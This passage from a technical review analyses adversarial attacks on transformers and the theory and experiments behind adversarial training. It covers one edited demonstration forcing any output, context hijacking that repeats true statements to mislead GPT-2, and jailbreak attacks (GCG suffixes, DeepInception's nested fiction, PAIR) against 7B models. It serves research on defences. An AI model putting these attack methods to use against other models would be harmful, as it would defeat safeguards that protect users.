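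These rates cannot be compared across defences, because each test followed the original paper's set-up, but they do show how loose an upper bound on robustness can be. For Reznik and colleagues' four image models, measured robustness was between 1.6 and 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For many of the language defences, adaptive tests eliminated nearly all the robustness measured in the original tests. Part of the reason is that gradient methods search images well and with little compute, whereas automated searches over text are slow and unreliable, and skilled people routinely find better attacks. A language model that survives an automated attack has therefore passed a weaker test than an image model that survives AutoAttack.

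### What a theory should explain

Adversarial training works on images, at least against the strongest attacks now available, and the experiments are reliable enough to give theorists a definite result to explain. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observes that an attacker can often reduce an undefended model's accuracy to that of random guessing. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, that is 0.1%.

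Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues changed only the number of attack steps in the last stage of training a ViT-B/16. Going from one step to three raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%. Bunzel found larger losses when comparing robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture, averaging 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure falls to 14.0 when only exact architecture matches are counted. Of the 184 models with a match, only two had higher clean accuracy than their counterparts, by about 0.4 points each.

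Robust training also needs more data, and transformers seem to need it especially. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of artificial images from a generative model. With only the real training set, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine artificial images for every real one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. More varied data can help even without more training. When Wang and colleagues gave a ViT-L/16 a collection ten times the size of ImageNet but kept the number of samples processed during training the same, robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.0. The larger ViT-H/14 gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy over ViT-L/16 when both trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points when both trained on the larger collection.

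In these experiments, extra data raised both clean and robust accuracy. So at least part of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training must be due to a shortage of data rather than a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Experiments can't easily show how much of the drop would remain with unlimited data, but a theorem about a known data distribution could.

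## Proofs for linear attention when the query is attacked

Two papers prove theorems of this kind for transformers with linear attention. In both, the prompt holds clean demonstrations of a task and the attacker perturbs only the query. Neither paper covers attacks that edit the demonstrations. Kumano and colleagues analyse a single attention layer. The other paper, by Kumano, allows any number of layers and proves considerably more.

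Both aim to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, since every new task currently needs its own run. If a model adversarially trained on many tasks stayed robust on a new one with only ordinary examples in its prompt, a large developer could train it once and others could reuse it.

Both papers use linear attention with a mask that stops every token, including the query, from attending to the query. The demonstrations alone then determine a weight vector w. The model's output for a query x is the product w·x, and the sign of the output is the predicted label, +1 or −1. This holds at any depth, because each layer multiplies the query by a matrix that depends only on the demonstrations. A perturbation δ changes the output by exactly w·δ, so the worst case has a formula:

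worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖

‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights for an ℓ∞ budget and the Euclidean length of w for an ℓ2 budget. One can therefore calculate a model's exact robust accuracy on a test set. Softmax attention has no such formula, which is the main reason the proofs don't apply to it.

### One layer, with strong and weak features

In the training tasks of Kumano and colleagues, each input has d features. In task c, feature c equals the label, and every other feature has the label's sign but a random size between 0 and λ, where λ is less than one. Feature c is called "robust" because a small perturbation can't reverse its sign, and the others are called "non-robust". In a photograph, an object's shape would be a robust feature, and a faint texture that people don't notice would be a non-robust one. Since c varies from task to task, the model has to find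 the robust feature from the demonstrations.

The attacker may shift every feature by up to ε. A feature with a positive weight then contributes its weight times (its average size − ε) to the average worst-case margin. Non-robust features have an average size of λ/2, so any weight on them lowers this margin once ε exceeds λ/2.

Training looks for the parameters, each between 0 and 1, that make the average worst-case margin as large as possible. Kumano and colleagues solve this problem exactly for some budgets. With d = 20 and λ = 0.1, the solutions are:

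- For ε from 0 to about 0.074, adversarial training gives the same model as standard training. It puts equal weight on every feature, and the demonstrations affect only the size of its output, never the sign.
- At ε = 0.0975, the attack exactly cancels the average margin of that equal-weight model. The features add up to 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the attack removes 20 × 0.0975 = 1.95. The best model now weights each feature by the average, over the demonstrations, of that feature times the sum of the label and all the features. With many demonstrations, the robust feature gets a weight of 2.95 and each of the others gets 0.15. The average clean margin is 3.09, and the attack removes only 0.56 of it.
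- From ε ≈ 0.94 upwards, the best parameters are all zero, and the model outputs zero for every query.

The theorem gives the robust solution only at that budget and does not cover most of the range between 0.074 and 0.94. Kumano and colleagues trained models by stochastic gradient descent at one budget of each kind and found the predicted parameters every time.

The collapse to zero starts at

ε = λ/2 + 1.5(2 − λ) / ((d − 1)λ² + 3)

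and this threshold falls as the number of features grows. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.76 for 100 features but only 0.08 for 10,000, which is smaller than the largest non-robust features. The tasks themselves remain easy at that budget. A rule that finds the feature with the largest absolute value and outputs its sign is right under any perturbation below 0.5. One layer of linear attention can't carry out this rule, so the failure comes from the architecture and not from the data.

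New tasks can look quite different from the training tasks. Suppose that one has R robust features of typical size α and V non-robust ones of typical size β. Leaving out constants and positive factors, the average worst-case margins are:

standard model: Rα + Vβ − (R + V)ε

adversarially trained model: Rα² + Vβ² − (Rα + Vβ)ε

The squares appear because the adversarially trained model weights each feature roughly in proportion to its size. If α = 160/255, β = 8/255 and ε = 2β, robust features are 20 times as large as non-robust ones, and the standard model's margin stays positive while there are fewer than 18 non-robust features for each robust one. For the adversarially trained model, the limit is 360. Kumano and colleagues state the limits more loosely as α/β and (α/β)², or about 20 and 400. The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

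Irrelevant features, such as a pixel that is always black, also make the standard model less robust. The attacker can perturb each one by up to ε, and none of them adds to the clean margin. The adversarially trained model puts little weight on them if the prompt has enough demonstrations.

Kumano and colleagues then tested both models on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

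| Data | ε (ℓ∞) | Standard: clean / robust accuracy | Adversarial: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, 100 features | 0.15 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| New synthetic task, 10 robust and 90 non-robust features | 0.2 | 100% / 0% | 99% / 95% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |

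The MNIST result is impressive for a single layer whose parameters came directly from the theorem, without training on images. The CIFAR-10 result is poor. The adversarial model scores 34%, while a classifier that gives every image the same label scores 50% on two equally common classes, attacked or not. However, the attack budget is about three times the usual 8/255.

A preprocessing step centres the data and flips the sign of every pixel that correlates negatively with the label, because the theory assumes that features correlate positively with the label. The flipping uses labelled examples, so part of the adaptation to a new task happens outside the transformer. For the standard model, all of the adaptation happens in preprocessing, since its prediction is the sign of the sum of the features.

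Robustness reduces clean accuracy here too. Suppose the one robust feature has the wrong sign on 10% of inputs, while the non-robust features are always right. With α/β = 20, the standard model is correct on every clean query once there are more than 20 non-robust features, because their combined contribution then exceeds that of the robust feature. The adversarially trained model relies on the robust feature and gets those 10% wrong until there are at least 320 non-robust features.

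Later training can also undo the robustness. If a user fine-tunes only the key-query matrix on clean data from one of the training tasks, the best solution is the standard model's matrix, so the model loses its robustness. Fine-tuning only the value matrix preserves the robustness.

### The best possible weight for Gaussian clusters

These theorems bound an average margin, and a positive average doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the margin were +10 on 20% of queries and −1 on the rest, the average would be 1.2, but the model would be wrong 80% of the time. Kumano raises this objection to the earlier paper, on which he was the first author. His new theorems concern robust error instead.

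In his setting, the Gaussian clusters for the two labels are centred at μ and −μ and have the same covariance matrix Σ. All tasks share μ and Σ, but each task applies its own random rotation to the clusters, so the model has to work out from the demonstrations which directions carry the signal. The attacker's budget is measured in the ℓ2 norm and must be smaller than the length of μ, since a larger budget would let the attacker move both cluster centres to the same point.

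In unrotated coordinates, the worst-case margin of a classifier with weight w has a normal distribution with mean μ·w − ε‖w‖ and variance wᵀΣw. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

robust error = Φ( −(μ·w − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) )

Without an attacker, the best weight is Σ⁻¹μ, which divides each feature's mean by its variance when the features are independent. With an attacker, it is

w* = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε

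Here I is the identity matrix. Each feature's weight becomes its mean divided by (its variance + τ), so a feature no longer gets an enormous weight just because its variance is tiny. The number τ is zero when ε is zero and grows as ε grows.

No classifier, linear or not, makes fewer errors under its worst attack than w* does. An attacker can ignore the classifier and always shift the input by −yτw*, which has length ε and is therefore within the budget. This moves the cluster centres to μ − τw* and its mirror image, and μ − τw* equals Σw* by the definition of w*. For clusters centred there, the classifier with the fewest errors has weight Σ⁻¹(Σw*) = w*. Every classifier therefore makes at least as many errors under this simple attack as w* makes under the worst attack. Kumano credits earlier work with the formula and uses it as the target for the transformer.

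For example, let μ = (1, 0.2) and let the two features have variances 1 and 0.04. Their standard deviations are 1 and 0.2, so the second feature is a fifth the size of the first but just as reliable. The standard weight is (1, 5), which scales the second feature up so that both count equally. With τ = 1, the robust weight is (1/2, 0.2/1.04), or about (0.5, 0.19). Its length is about 0.54, so it is the best weight for a budget of that size.

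| | Standard weight (1, 5) | Robust weight (0.5, 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin on clean queries | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| Amount the attack removes | 2.73 | 0.29 |
| Worst-case mean margin | −0.73 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Clean error | 7.9% | 14.1% |
| Robust error | 69.8% | 30.8% |

When attacking the standard weight, the attacker uses nearly the whole budget to shift the second feature by 0.53. This moves the feature's mean from 0.2 to −0.33, and the weight of 5 amplifies the change. The robust weight relies mainly on the first feature, which is too large for this budget to cancel.

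### How depth builds the weight

The transformer has to produce w* for a task that it has never met, using fixed parameters and the demonstrations in the prompt. When linear attention averages over many demonstrations, the result contains μ and the matrix S = Σ + μμᵀ, both in the rotated coordinates of the task at hand. In Kumano's simplest construction, all layers are identical and have one adjustable number ξ. The weight then depends on depth as follows:

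1 layer: ξμ

2 layers: 2ξμ + ξ²Sμ

3 layers: 3ξμ + 3ξ²Sμ + ξ³S²μ

Each extra layer adds one more power of S. Since Sμ is Σμ plus a multiple of μ, the weights from L layers are combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σᴸ⁻¹μ.

The number of powers of Σ needed to write w* depends on r, the number of different variances among the directions in which μ has a component. If Σ is the identity matrix, r is 1. In the example, r is 2 because the two features have different variances. A polynomial of degree r − 1 can take any values at r points, so one such polynomial equals 1/(variance + τ) at each of the r variances. Applying this polynomial to Σ and multiplying the result by μ gives w*. In the example, w* = 0.98μ − 0.48Σμ, which two layers can compute. In general, L ≥ r layers are enough.

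The simple construction doesn't prove this, because changing ξ only moves the weight along a curve, and the curve may miss w*. It does miss in the example, because reaching w* requires a negative multiple of Sμ and ξ² is never negative. Kumano's full proof uses more flexible layers. Each of the first r − 1 layers fixes the part of the weight that belongs to one eigenvalue of S, then removes the corresponding part of the features so that later layers don't change that part of the weight. The last layer fixes what remains.

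With these parameters, the robust error exceeds the robust Bayes error by an amount of order 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

The condition L ≥ r is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer layers may do nearly as well. In the example, a single layer that outputs a multiple of μ would have a robust error of 31.1%, compared with the optimum of 30.8%. Kumano also ran synthetic experiments with 100 features and r = 10. Robust error fell with depth and essentially reached the optimum at ten layers, but two layers came close.

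### What training finds

That suitable parameters exist doesn't mean that training will find them. Kumano's main theorem concerns the parameters, within a fixed bound on their size, that minimise the adversarial loss over T training tasks with N demonstrations each. On any task from the family, with high probability,

robust error − robust Bayes error ≤ C(1/√T + 1/N)

for some constant C. Both numbers have to grow for the bound to reach zero. Halving the first term takes four times as many tasks, and halving the second takes twice as many demonstrations. A new task's rotation practically never coincides with one from training, so the model can't succeed by memorising. But C depends on the dimension, the depth, the budget and the data, and Kumano doesn't calculate it. The theorem therefore doesn't say how many tasks would bring the gap below, say, one percentage point.

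The proof uses the formula for the worst-case margin, which makes the average adversarial loss a convex function of w with a single minimum, and that minimum points in the direction of w*. One network can produce this weight for every rotation, so with unlimited data any network that minimises the loss must do the same. With N demonstrations, the weight differs from the minimum by about 1/√N. Near the minimum, the error grows with the square of this distance, so it is about 1/N.

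Even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, standard training produces the direction Σ⁻¹μ. If r is at least 2, this differs from the direction of w*, and the robust error stays above the optimum by a fixed positive amount, which is 39 percentage points in the example. If r is 1, the two directions coincide, and standard training is as robust as adversarial training.

Both results assume a global minimiser. Kumano's theorem about training covers only two layers, and therefore r ≤ 2, and sets three of the four parameter matrices to the identity. Only the last key-query matrix changes, by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). The loss is convex in that matrix, so the flow can't get stuck, and after training time s the excess error is of order 1/s + 1/√T + 1/N. The theorem also assumes that the parameters stay bounded. More is known about training without an attacker.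 In *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent brings a single-layer transformer to a global optimum and the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

### The price in clean accuracy and demonstrations

For Gaussian clusters, part of the loss in clean accuracy remains even with unlimited data. Kumano proves that when r is at least 2 and the budget is above zero, an adversarially trained model's clean error stays above the best possible by a fixed amount. In the example, the model's clean error is 14.1%, and the best possible is 7.9%. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict on this kind of data, but the theorem doesn't show how much of the loss on photographs has the same cause.

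Robust prediction also needs more demonstrations. Kumano considers clusters whose centres lie at a distance of order √d from the origin and whose spread stays constant in every direction. The attacker's budget is large enough to remove all but a constant part of that distance. For large d, one demonstration is enough to come within a fixed amount of the best clean error, but coming equally close to the best robust error takes on the order of √d demonstrations.

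With N demonstrations, the squared angle between the estimated direction and the true one is of order 1/N, which reduces the margin by about √d/N. Without an attack, the margin is of order √d, large enough to tolerate this reduction even when N is 1. Under attack, only a constant margin remains, so N has to grow like √d to keep the reduction small. A weaker attack would require fewer demonstrations.

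Experiments with ten-layer linear transformers show a similar pattern. Kumano trained them on 1,000 synthetic tasks and tested them with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

| Demonstrations | Standard: clean / robust accuracy | Adversarial: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% / 52.8% | 92.4% / 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

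With more demonstrations, the standard model became more accurate on clean queries and less robust on average. The theory would predict this, since more demonstrations bring the model's weight closer to the fragile Σ⁻¹μ. But its robust accuracy varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 21 points in the last three rows.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that all tasks share μ and Σ is stronger than it looks, because the trained parameters can encode the covariance. A two-layer network that produces 0.98μ − 0.48Σμ, the right weight for the example, can fail on a task in which the first feature has a variance of 4 instead of 1. Its weight on that feature, the most important one, becomes 0.98 − 0.48 × 4, or about −0.94. This has the wrong sign, and the network would misclassify about 68% of clean queries. Other networks that are optimal on the original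 tasks might cope better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. An "unseen task" in this theory is a new rotation of familiar clusters. Kumano leaves task-dependent means and covariances, and inputs that aren't Gaussian, to future work.

The Gaussian assumption matters because it makes the best robust classifier linear. Masked linear attention can produce only classifiers that are linear in the query, whatever its depth. If two classes had the same centre and differed only in spread, no number of such layers would separate them.

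The mask is also essential. Without it, the averages that multiply the query would include the query itself, so the output would no longer be linear in the perturbation, even though the attention is linear.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, none of which the theorems cover. Each task was to distinguish two classes of photographs from Tiny ImageNet or Caltech-256, given 50 clean demonstrations of each class. The test classes never appeared in training. The model received 512 principal components of each image instead of its pixels. The attacker could change the query's components by an ℓ2 distance of up to about 2.3. Spread evenly over a 64 × 64 colour image, that is about 2% of the range of each pixel value.

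| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The robust accuracies are again upper bounds, because they come from only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The other two don't suit this type of model. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by about 25 points on Tiny ImageNet and 39 points on Caltech-256. But a model that always gives the same answer would score 50% under any attack, and on Tiny ImageNet the adversarially trained model barely beat that while losing ten points of clean accuracy. The Caltech-256 result is more encouraging, because robust accuracy stayed well above 50% on classes the model had never seen, and clean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, less than the variation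 between runs.

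## Proofs for linear attention when the prompt's examples are attacked

The demonstrations determine the model's weight vector, so an attacker who edits them can change it, while one who can change only the query cannot. The theorems for attacks on the demonstrations are much less encouraging than Kumano's. If the edits are unlimited, a trained linear layer has no robustness. For limited edits, researchers have proved upper bounds on the error, but these are too loose to show that the model still gives useful answers.

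### One edited example can force any answer

Anwar and colleagues study a single layer of linear attention trained on many regression tasks. For a prompt with N demonstrations, its prediction for the query q is

prediction = [ y₁(x₁·Wq) + y₂(x₂·Wq) + … + y_N(x_N·Wq) ] / N

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of demonstration i, and W is a matrix that combines the layer's key, query and value weights. Training fixes W, so changes to the prompt don't affect it. If the inputs have identity covariance and the training prompts are long, W is close to the identity matrix, so we can leave it out of a small example.

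Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + x₂ (here x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates of an input) and the query is (1, 1), whose correct label is 3. The prompt holds four demonstrations:

| Input | Label | Input · query | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −2 | 1.5 |

The contributions add up to 3, so the model's prediction is correct. Suppose an attacker replaces the first demonstration to make the model predict −10. The other three still contribute 1.5, so the replacement must contribute −11.5, which means its label times its input's inner product with the query must equal −46. The attacker can keep the input and change the label from 3 to −23, or keep the label and move the input to about (−7.7, −7.7).

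The attacker can reach any other target the same way, by solving one linear equation. Anwar and colleagues prove that with Gaussian inputs this attack succeeds with probability one, whichever demonstration the attacker replaces and however long the model has trained. The table includes an example of the probability-zero exception, the input (1, −1), which is at right angles to the query, so changing its label doesn't change the prediction.

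The layer adds up contributions and has no step that could detect −23 as an outlier among labels between −3 and 3. The model has learned a reasonable algorithm, but it isn't robust. Ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear rule, has the same weakness because its prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels.

The result depends on allowing edits of any size. Each demonstration's contribution is divided by N, the number of demonstrations, so forcing a given change in the output takes an edit ten times as large with 40 demonstrations as with four. If inputs and labels had a maximum size, the influence of one demonstration would shrink in proportion to 1/N.

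### What happens in GPT-2-style models

Anwar and colleagues also attacked small softmax transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. The standard version had eight layers and 6.4 million parameters, and learned the same kind of regression task from prompts with 40 demonstrations of dimension 20. No formula gives the attack for these models, so the researchers used 100 steps of gradient descent to search for one that would make the model output the answer an unrelated weight vector would give.

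Changing one input brought the output very close to the target. Label attacks usually had to change several demonstrations, whereas one label suffices in the linear model. An attacker can adjust 20 coordinates in an input but only one in a label, and layer normalisation prevents a very large label from producing a very large value vector. But part of the difference may arise because the gradient search misses labels that would work. A similar attack on ordinary least squares also did much worse with one label than with one input, even though changing one label can almost always produce any output in that model.

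Adversarial training made the models much more robust. At each training step, a five-step version of the attack altered one or three demonstrations. Models trained on three altered demonstrations became much more robust to attacks on seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an ordinary model worked about as well as 500,000 steps from scratch. Training against altered inputs also protected well against attacks that changed inputs and labels together, but only modestly against altered labels alone. Clean accuracy fell slightly with training against altered inputs and moderately with training against altered labels. Anwar and colleagues call the success of adversarial training surprising, because robust regression is hard even for algorithms designed for it. They also warn that the task is simple. The measured robustness might also be lower if the attack searched for more than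 100 steps.

Longer prompts made the models more robust when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed. This agrees with the linear formula, in which altering k of N demonstrations gives the attacker a share k/N of the sum. Increasing the number of layers from 2 to 16 did not consistently improve robustness.

Anwar and colleagues calculated attacks from the linear formula and tested them on linear transformers and GPT-2-style models. In linear transformers trained by ordinary gradient descent, the attacks moved the output almost exactly to the target. In GPT-2-style models of every depth tested, the same prompts raised the error but did not move the output to the target. This difference matters most for the rest of the theory because some earlier work had suggested that these models carry out one step of gradient descent, in which case the attacks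 should have reached the target.

Attacks also transferred poorly between GPT-2-style models and ordinary least squares, the other algorithm researchers have proposed to explain what such models do. The mismatch grew as the attack's target moved further from the correct answer. It was larger for inputs altered to attack the transformer than for those altered to attack least squares, which suggests that the transformer has weaknesses that least squares lacks.

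Failure to transfer is not conclusive evidence that two models use different algorithms. Few attacks also transferred between large GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random starting weights, even though the models were equally accurate on clean prompts. Attacks did transfer between smaller models with three or six layers. Anwar and colleagues note that poor transfer could reflect different algorithms or different parameter settings of the same algorithm.

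Whichever explanation is right, linear attention is an imperfect stand-in for softmax attention, because two models can agree on clean prompts and fail on different altered ones. The linear formula gives the worst prompt for the linear model, but the error on that prompt doesn't give the exact worst-case error of a softmax model. The linear theory did correctly suggest that one altered input can be enough to make a model fail and that the proportion of altered examples matters. Such predictions are useful, but each one needs its own test on softmax models.

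### True examples that mislead

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker can mislead a model with correct examples. GPT-2 normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the prompt first repeats the true statement that Nadal is not good at playing basketball, the model eventually answers "basketball". The 12-layer version switched after two repetitions, the 24-layer version after eight and the 36-layer version after eleven.

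In their mathematical version, each task has a weight vector w that labels an input +1 or −1 by the sign of w·x. These vectors vary around a common direction, which the model can memorise in training, so it usually answers correctly without any demonstrations. At test time, the prompt's only demonstrations are k copies of one misleading example. The attacker constructs this example by moving the query to the boundary between the classes and giving it the opposite label, which would be correct just across the boundary.

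Li and colleagues show that a linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on the demonstrations, starting from a memorised weight vector. They find the starting point and step size that minimise the error on clean training prompts. When each training prompt has n demonstrations of dimension d, the best step size is of order 1/(nL), up to logarithmic factors.

The effect of the misleading copies follows from this. Every step moves the model's output on the misleading example towards the wrong label, and multiplies the remaining gap by one minus (step size × k × the squared length of the input). The squared length is about d, so after L steps the share of the gap that remains is roughly

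(1 − kd/(nL))ᴸ

As this share grows, more of the memorised answer remains. The theorem bounds the error by c₁ − c₂ times this expression, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and the term kd/(nL) is multiplied by an unspecified factor. The bound improves with more layers and longer training prompts, and worsens with more misleading copies.

The theory correctly predicts that depth helps, but it explains little of the size of the effect in GPT-2. If the unspecified factor is 1 and kd/n is 0.5, one layer leaves a share of 0.50, two layers leave 0.56, eight leave 0.60, and no number of layers can leave more than 0.61. Doubling the length of the training prompts does far more, raising the share for a single layer from 0.50 to 0.75. In the theory, going from 12 layers to 36 adds about 2% to the number of copies needed to close half the gap, whereas in GPT-2 the number of repetitions rose from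 two to eleven. The larger GPT-2 models are also wider and have more parameters, so they may simply encode more strongly the fact that Nadal plays tennis.

It also covers a narrow range of cases. The training prompts need at least about d² demonstrations, and the number of misleading copies must lie between about n/d^1.5 and n/d. For d = 20 and n = 400, ignoring constants and logarithms, the range is about 4 to 20 copies. A separate lemma shows that with fewer copies, the model does about as well as it would from memory alone.

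The February 2025 preprint's argument also has a gap. It assumes equal step sizes in all layers on the grounds that reordering the steps doesn't change the result. That fact doesn't imply that equal steps are best, and for many quadratic problems unequal steps converge faster. The theorem therefore describes the best equal-step procedure, and a trained transformer may do something else.

In experiments, trained linear transformers nevertheless followed the predicted trends. Accuracy fell towards 50% as the number of misleading copies grew, and it fell more slowly in deeper models and in those trained on longer prompts. This is compatible with Anwar and colleagues' finding that depth doesn't help, because their attacker searches for the worst edit against each model, while here every model gets the same misleading example.

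A more general claim about size comes from Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*. Their adversary doesn't edit a prompt but shifts the distribution from which the tasks come. The shift can be up to ε in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. For one layer of linear attention with heads of width m, they state the bound

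worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ε√(d/m) + C₂ε²/√N + a term of order 1/N

From this they conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows like √m. But the proof doesn't derive the factor √(d/m). Its formula for how sensitive the prediction is to the task doesn't contain m, and they add the dependence on m afterwards as a "scaling assumption". They checked the derivation in the proof language Lean, with the probability theory supplied as axioms, but this check can't justify the assumptions it starts from.

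The proof also assumes that the layer performs exact ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. Ridge regression inverts a matrix built from the prompt's inputs, but the W in Anwar and colleagues' formula is the same for every prompt. One layer can therefore only approximate ridge regression, and the approximation is good only when the covariance of the prompt's inputs is close to its expected value.

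The experiments are suggestive at best. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models with some demonstration labels flipped and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which each model's accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, this share was 44% for the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model, 51% and 59% for the next two sizes, and 47% for the largest. A model that stays accurate with more than half of the labels flipped is probably relying on prior knowledge of the task, so the test may measure that knowledge more than robust learning from examples.

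### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* criticises the unlimited edits in Anwar and colleagues' theorem, since a real attacker has to choose tokens from a finite vocabulary. In its attack, the attacker appends correctly labelled demonstrations to N clean ones and may move each added input by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. The added demonstrations represent a jailbreak suffix. The theorem shows how the error depends on the number of added demonstrations in training, K, and at test time, k.

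The worst perturbation is hard to calculate during training, so the analysis replaces the adversarial loss by an upper bound with an exact formula, called a surrogate loss. Training on the surrogate by gradient flow has a known end point. When the inputs have identity covariance, the final W is the identity matrix multiplied by

s(K) = 1 / [ (N + K + 1 + d)/(N + K) + ε²dK²/(N + K)² ]

All that adversarial training does in this case is shrink the prediction towards zero, and the shrinkage grows with K and ε. The worst-case squared error at test time is then at most

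2d·[ 1 + s(K)²/s(k) ]

The main result simplifies the general version of this bound. It assumes that K and k are at most of order N and that ε is of order √d, which lets the attacker move each input by about its own length. Up to constants, the error is then at most

d + d²/N + N²k²/K⁴

The last term stays the same if K grows in proportion to √k. Training therefore needs a suffix only twice as long to keep the same bound against an attack suffix four times as long, which is the paper's central claim.

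The bound doesn't show that the trained model is any good, however. A model that ignores its prompt and always outputs zero has an error of d/2 under any attack, because the attacker leaves the query and its true answer alone. The bound can never fall below 2d, four times as much. The following figures come from the formulas above with d = 20, N = 100, ε = √20 and an attack on 100 added demonstrations:

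| Added demonstrations in training | Average prediction as a share of the true answer | Upper bound on worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 2,802 |
| 10 | 22% | 240 |
| 100 | 1% | 40.4 |
| A model that always outputs zero | 0% | 10 (exact) |

Ten added demonstrations remove most of the bound, which fits the claim that short suffixes have a large effect. But the model achieves this reduction by giving answers that average 22% of the correct size. Adversarial training for language models includes a second loss that rewards good answers to ordinary requests. The theory omits this loss, so it can't be used to determine how robust a model can become while remaining useful.

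The experiments, on five language models with seven or eight billion parameters, provide better support for the practical advice. Training used suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens from GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for effective tokens, and testing used suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When GCG was also the test attack, the correlation between its success rate and √k/K was above 0.7 in all five models. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the success of every suffix attack by at least 30%, even at 120 tokens. That training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

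The correlation was less reliable with other attacks. For the GCQ attack, it was about 0.7 in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but zero in Llama-3-8B. For AmpleGCG and AutoDAN, there was no correlation in most models, which the paper attributes to success rates that were already near zero and so had little room to vary. Even a strong correlation doesn't confirm the square root, because attacks succeed more often as k grows and less often as K grows, so k/K would probably correlate with success too. A test of the theory would have to compare the two ratios.

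Training with 20-token suffixes stopped DeepInception, an attack that uses no suffix and hides the request in nested fictional scenes. Its success rate fell from 76% to zero against Vicuna-7B and from 89% to zero against Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR, which also uses no suffix and has another language model rewrite the request, still succeeded against Vicuna about half the time, down from 84%, and longer training suffixes didn't help.

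### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

To explain why training on perturbed embeddings also protects a model against changes to the text, Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix E, which turns each input x into Ex, to the one-layer linear model. In training, the attacker may move the embedding of every demonstration by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes the last k of the N inputs by up to ε′ each, before they reach E.

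Linear attention uses each embedding twice, once as a key and once as a value. A perturbation can therefore act through the values, through the keys or through both, and the surrogate loss has a term for each:

surrogate loss = 2 × clean squared error + ε²·(values) + ε²·(keys) + ε⁴·(both)

The terms for values and for both contain a factor that measures how much the layer's values depend on the inputs, as opposed to the labels. Training from the assumed starting weights keeps this factor at zero, so the two terms vanish. This leaves ordinary regression plus a penalty on the keys term, which grows with the size of the weights that produce the attention scores. Smaller weights make the scores less sensitive to a change in an embedding, and therefore to a change in the text, which reaches attention only through the embedding.

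This explanation is sensible for edits to existing examples, but it doesn't cover added tokens, because the theorem's attacker can only change examples already in the prompt.

The theorem itself bounds the worst-case squared error at test time. Write σ₁ to σ_d for the singular values of E, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and σ_min for the smallest of them. Then

error ≤ C₁ · (1 + kε′²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

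The proof requires the embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs. Language models satisfy this if one counts each vocabulary entry as an input dimension, since their vocabularies usually have tens of thousands of entries and their embeddings have a few thousand dimensions.

When the singular values are fixed, a larger ε makes the first term smaller. Fu and Wang use this to explain why embedding training works, but their explanation is limited in three ways.

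The constant C₂ doesn't shrink as ε grows. With E fixed, a very large ε drives both the model's output and the first term of the bound to zero. A falling bound is therefore consistent with a model that resists attacks because its output is close to zero, as in the earlier theorem on suffixes.

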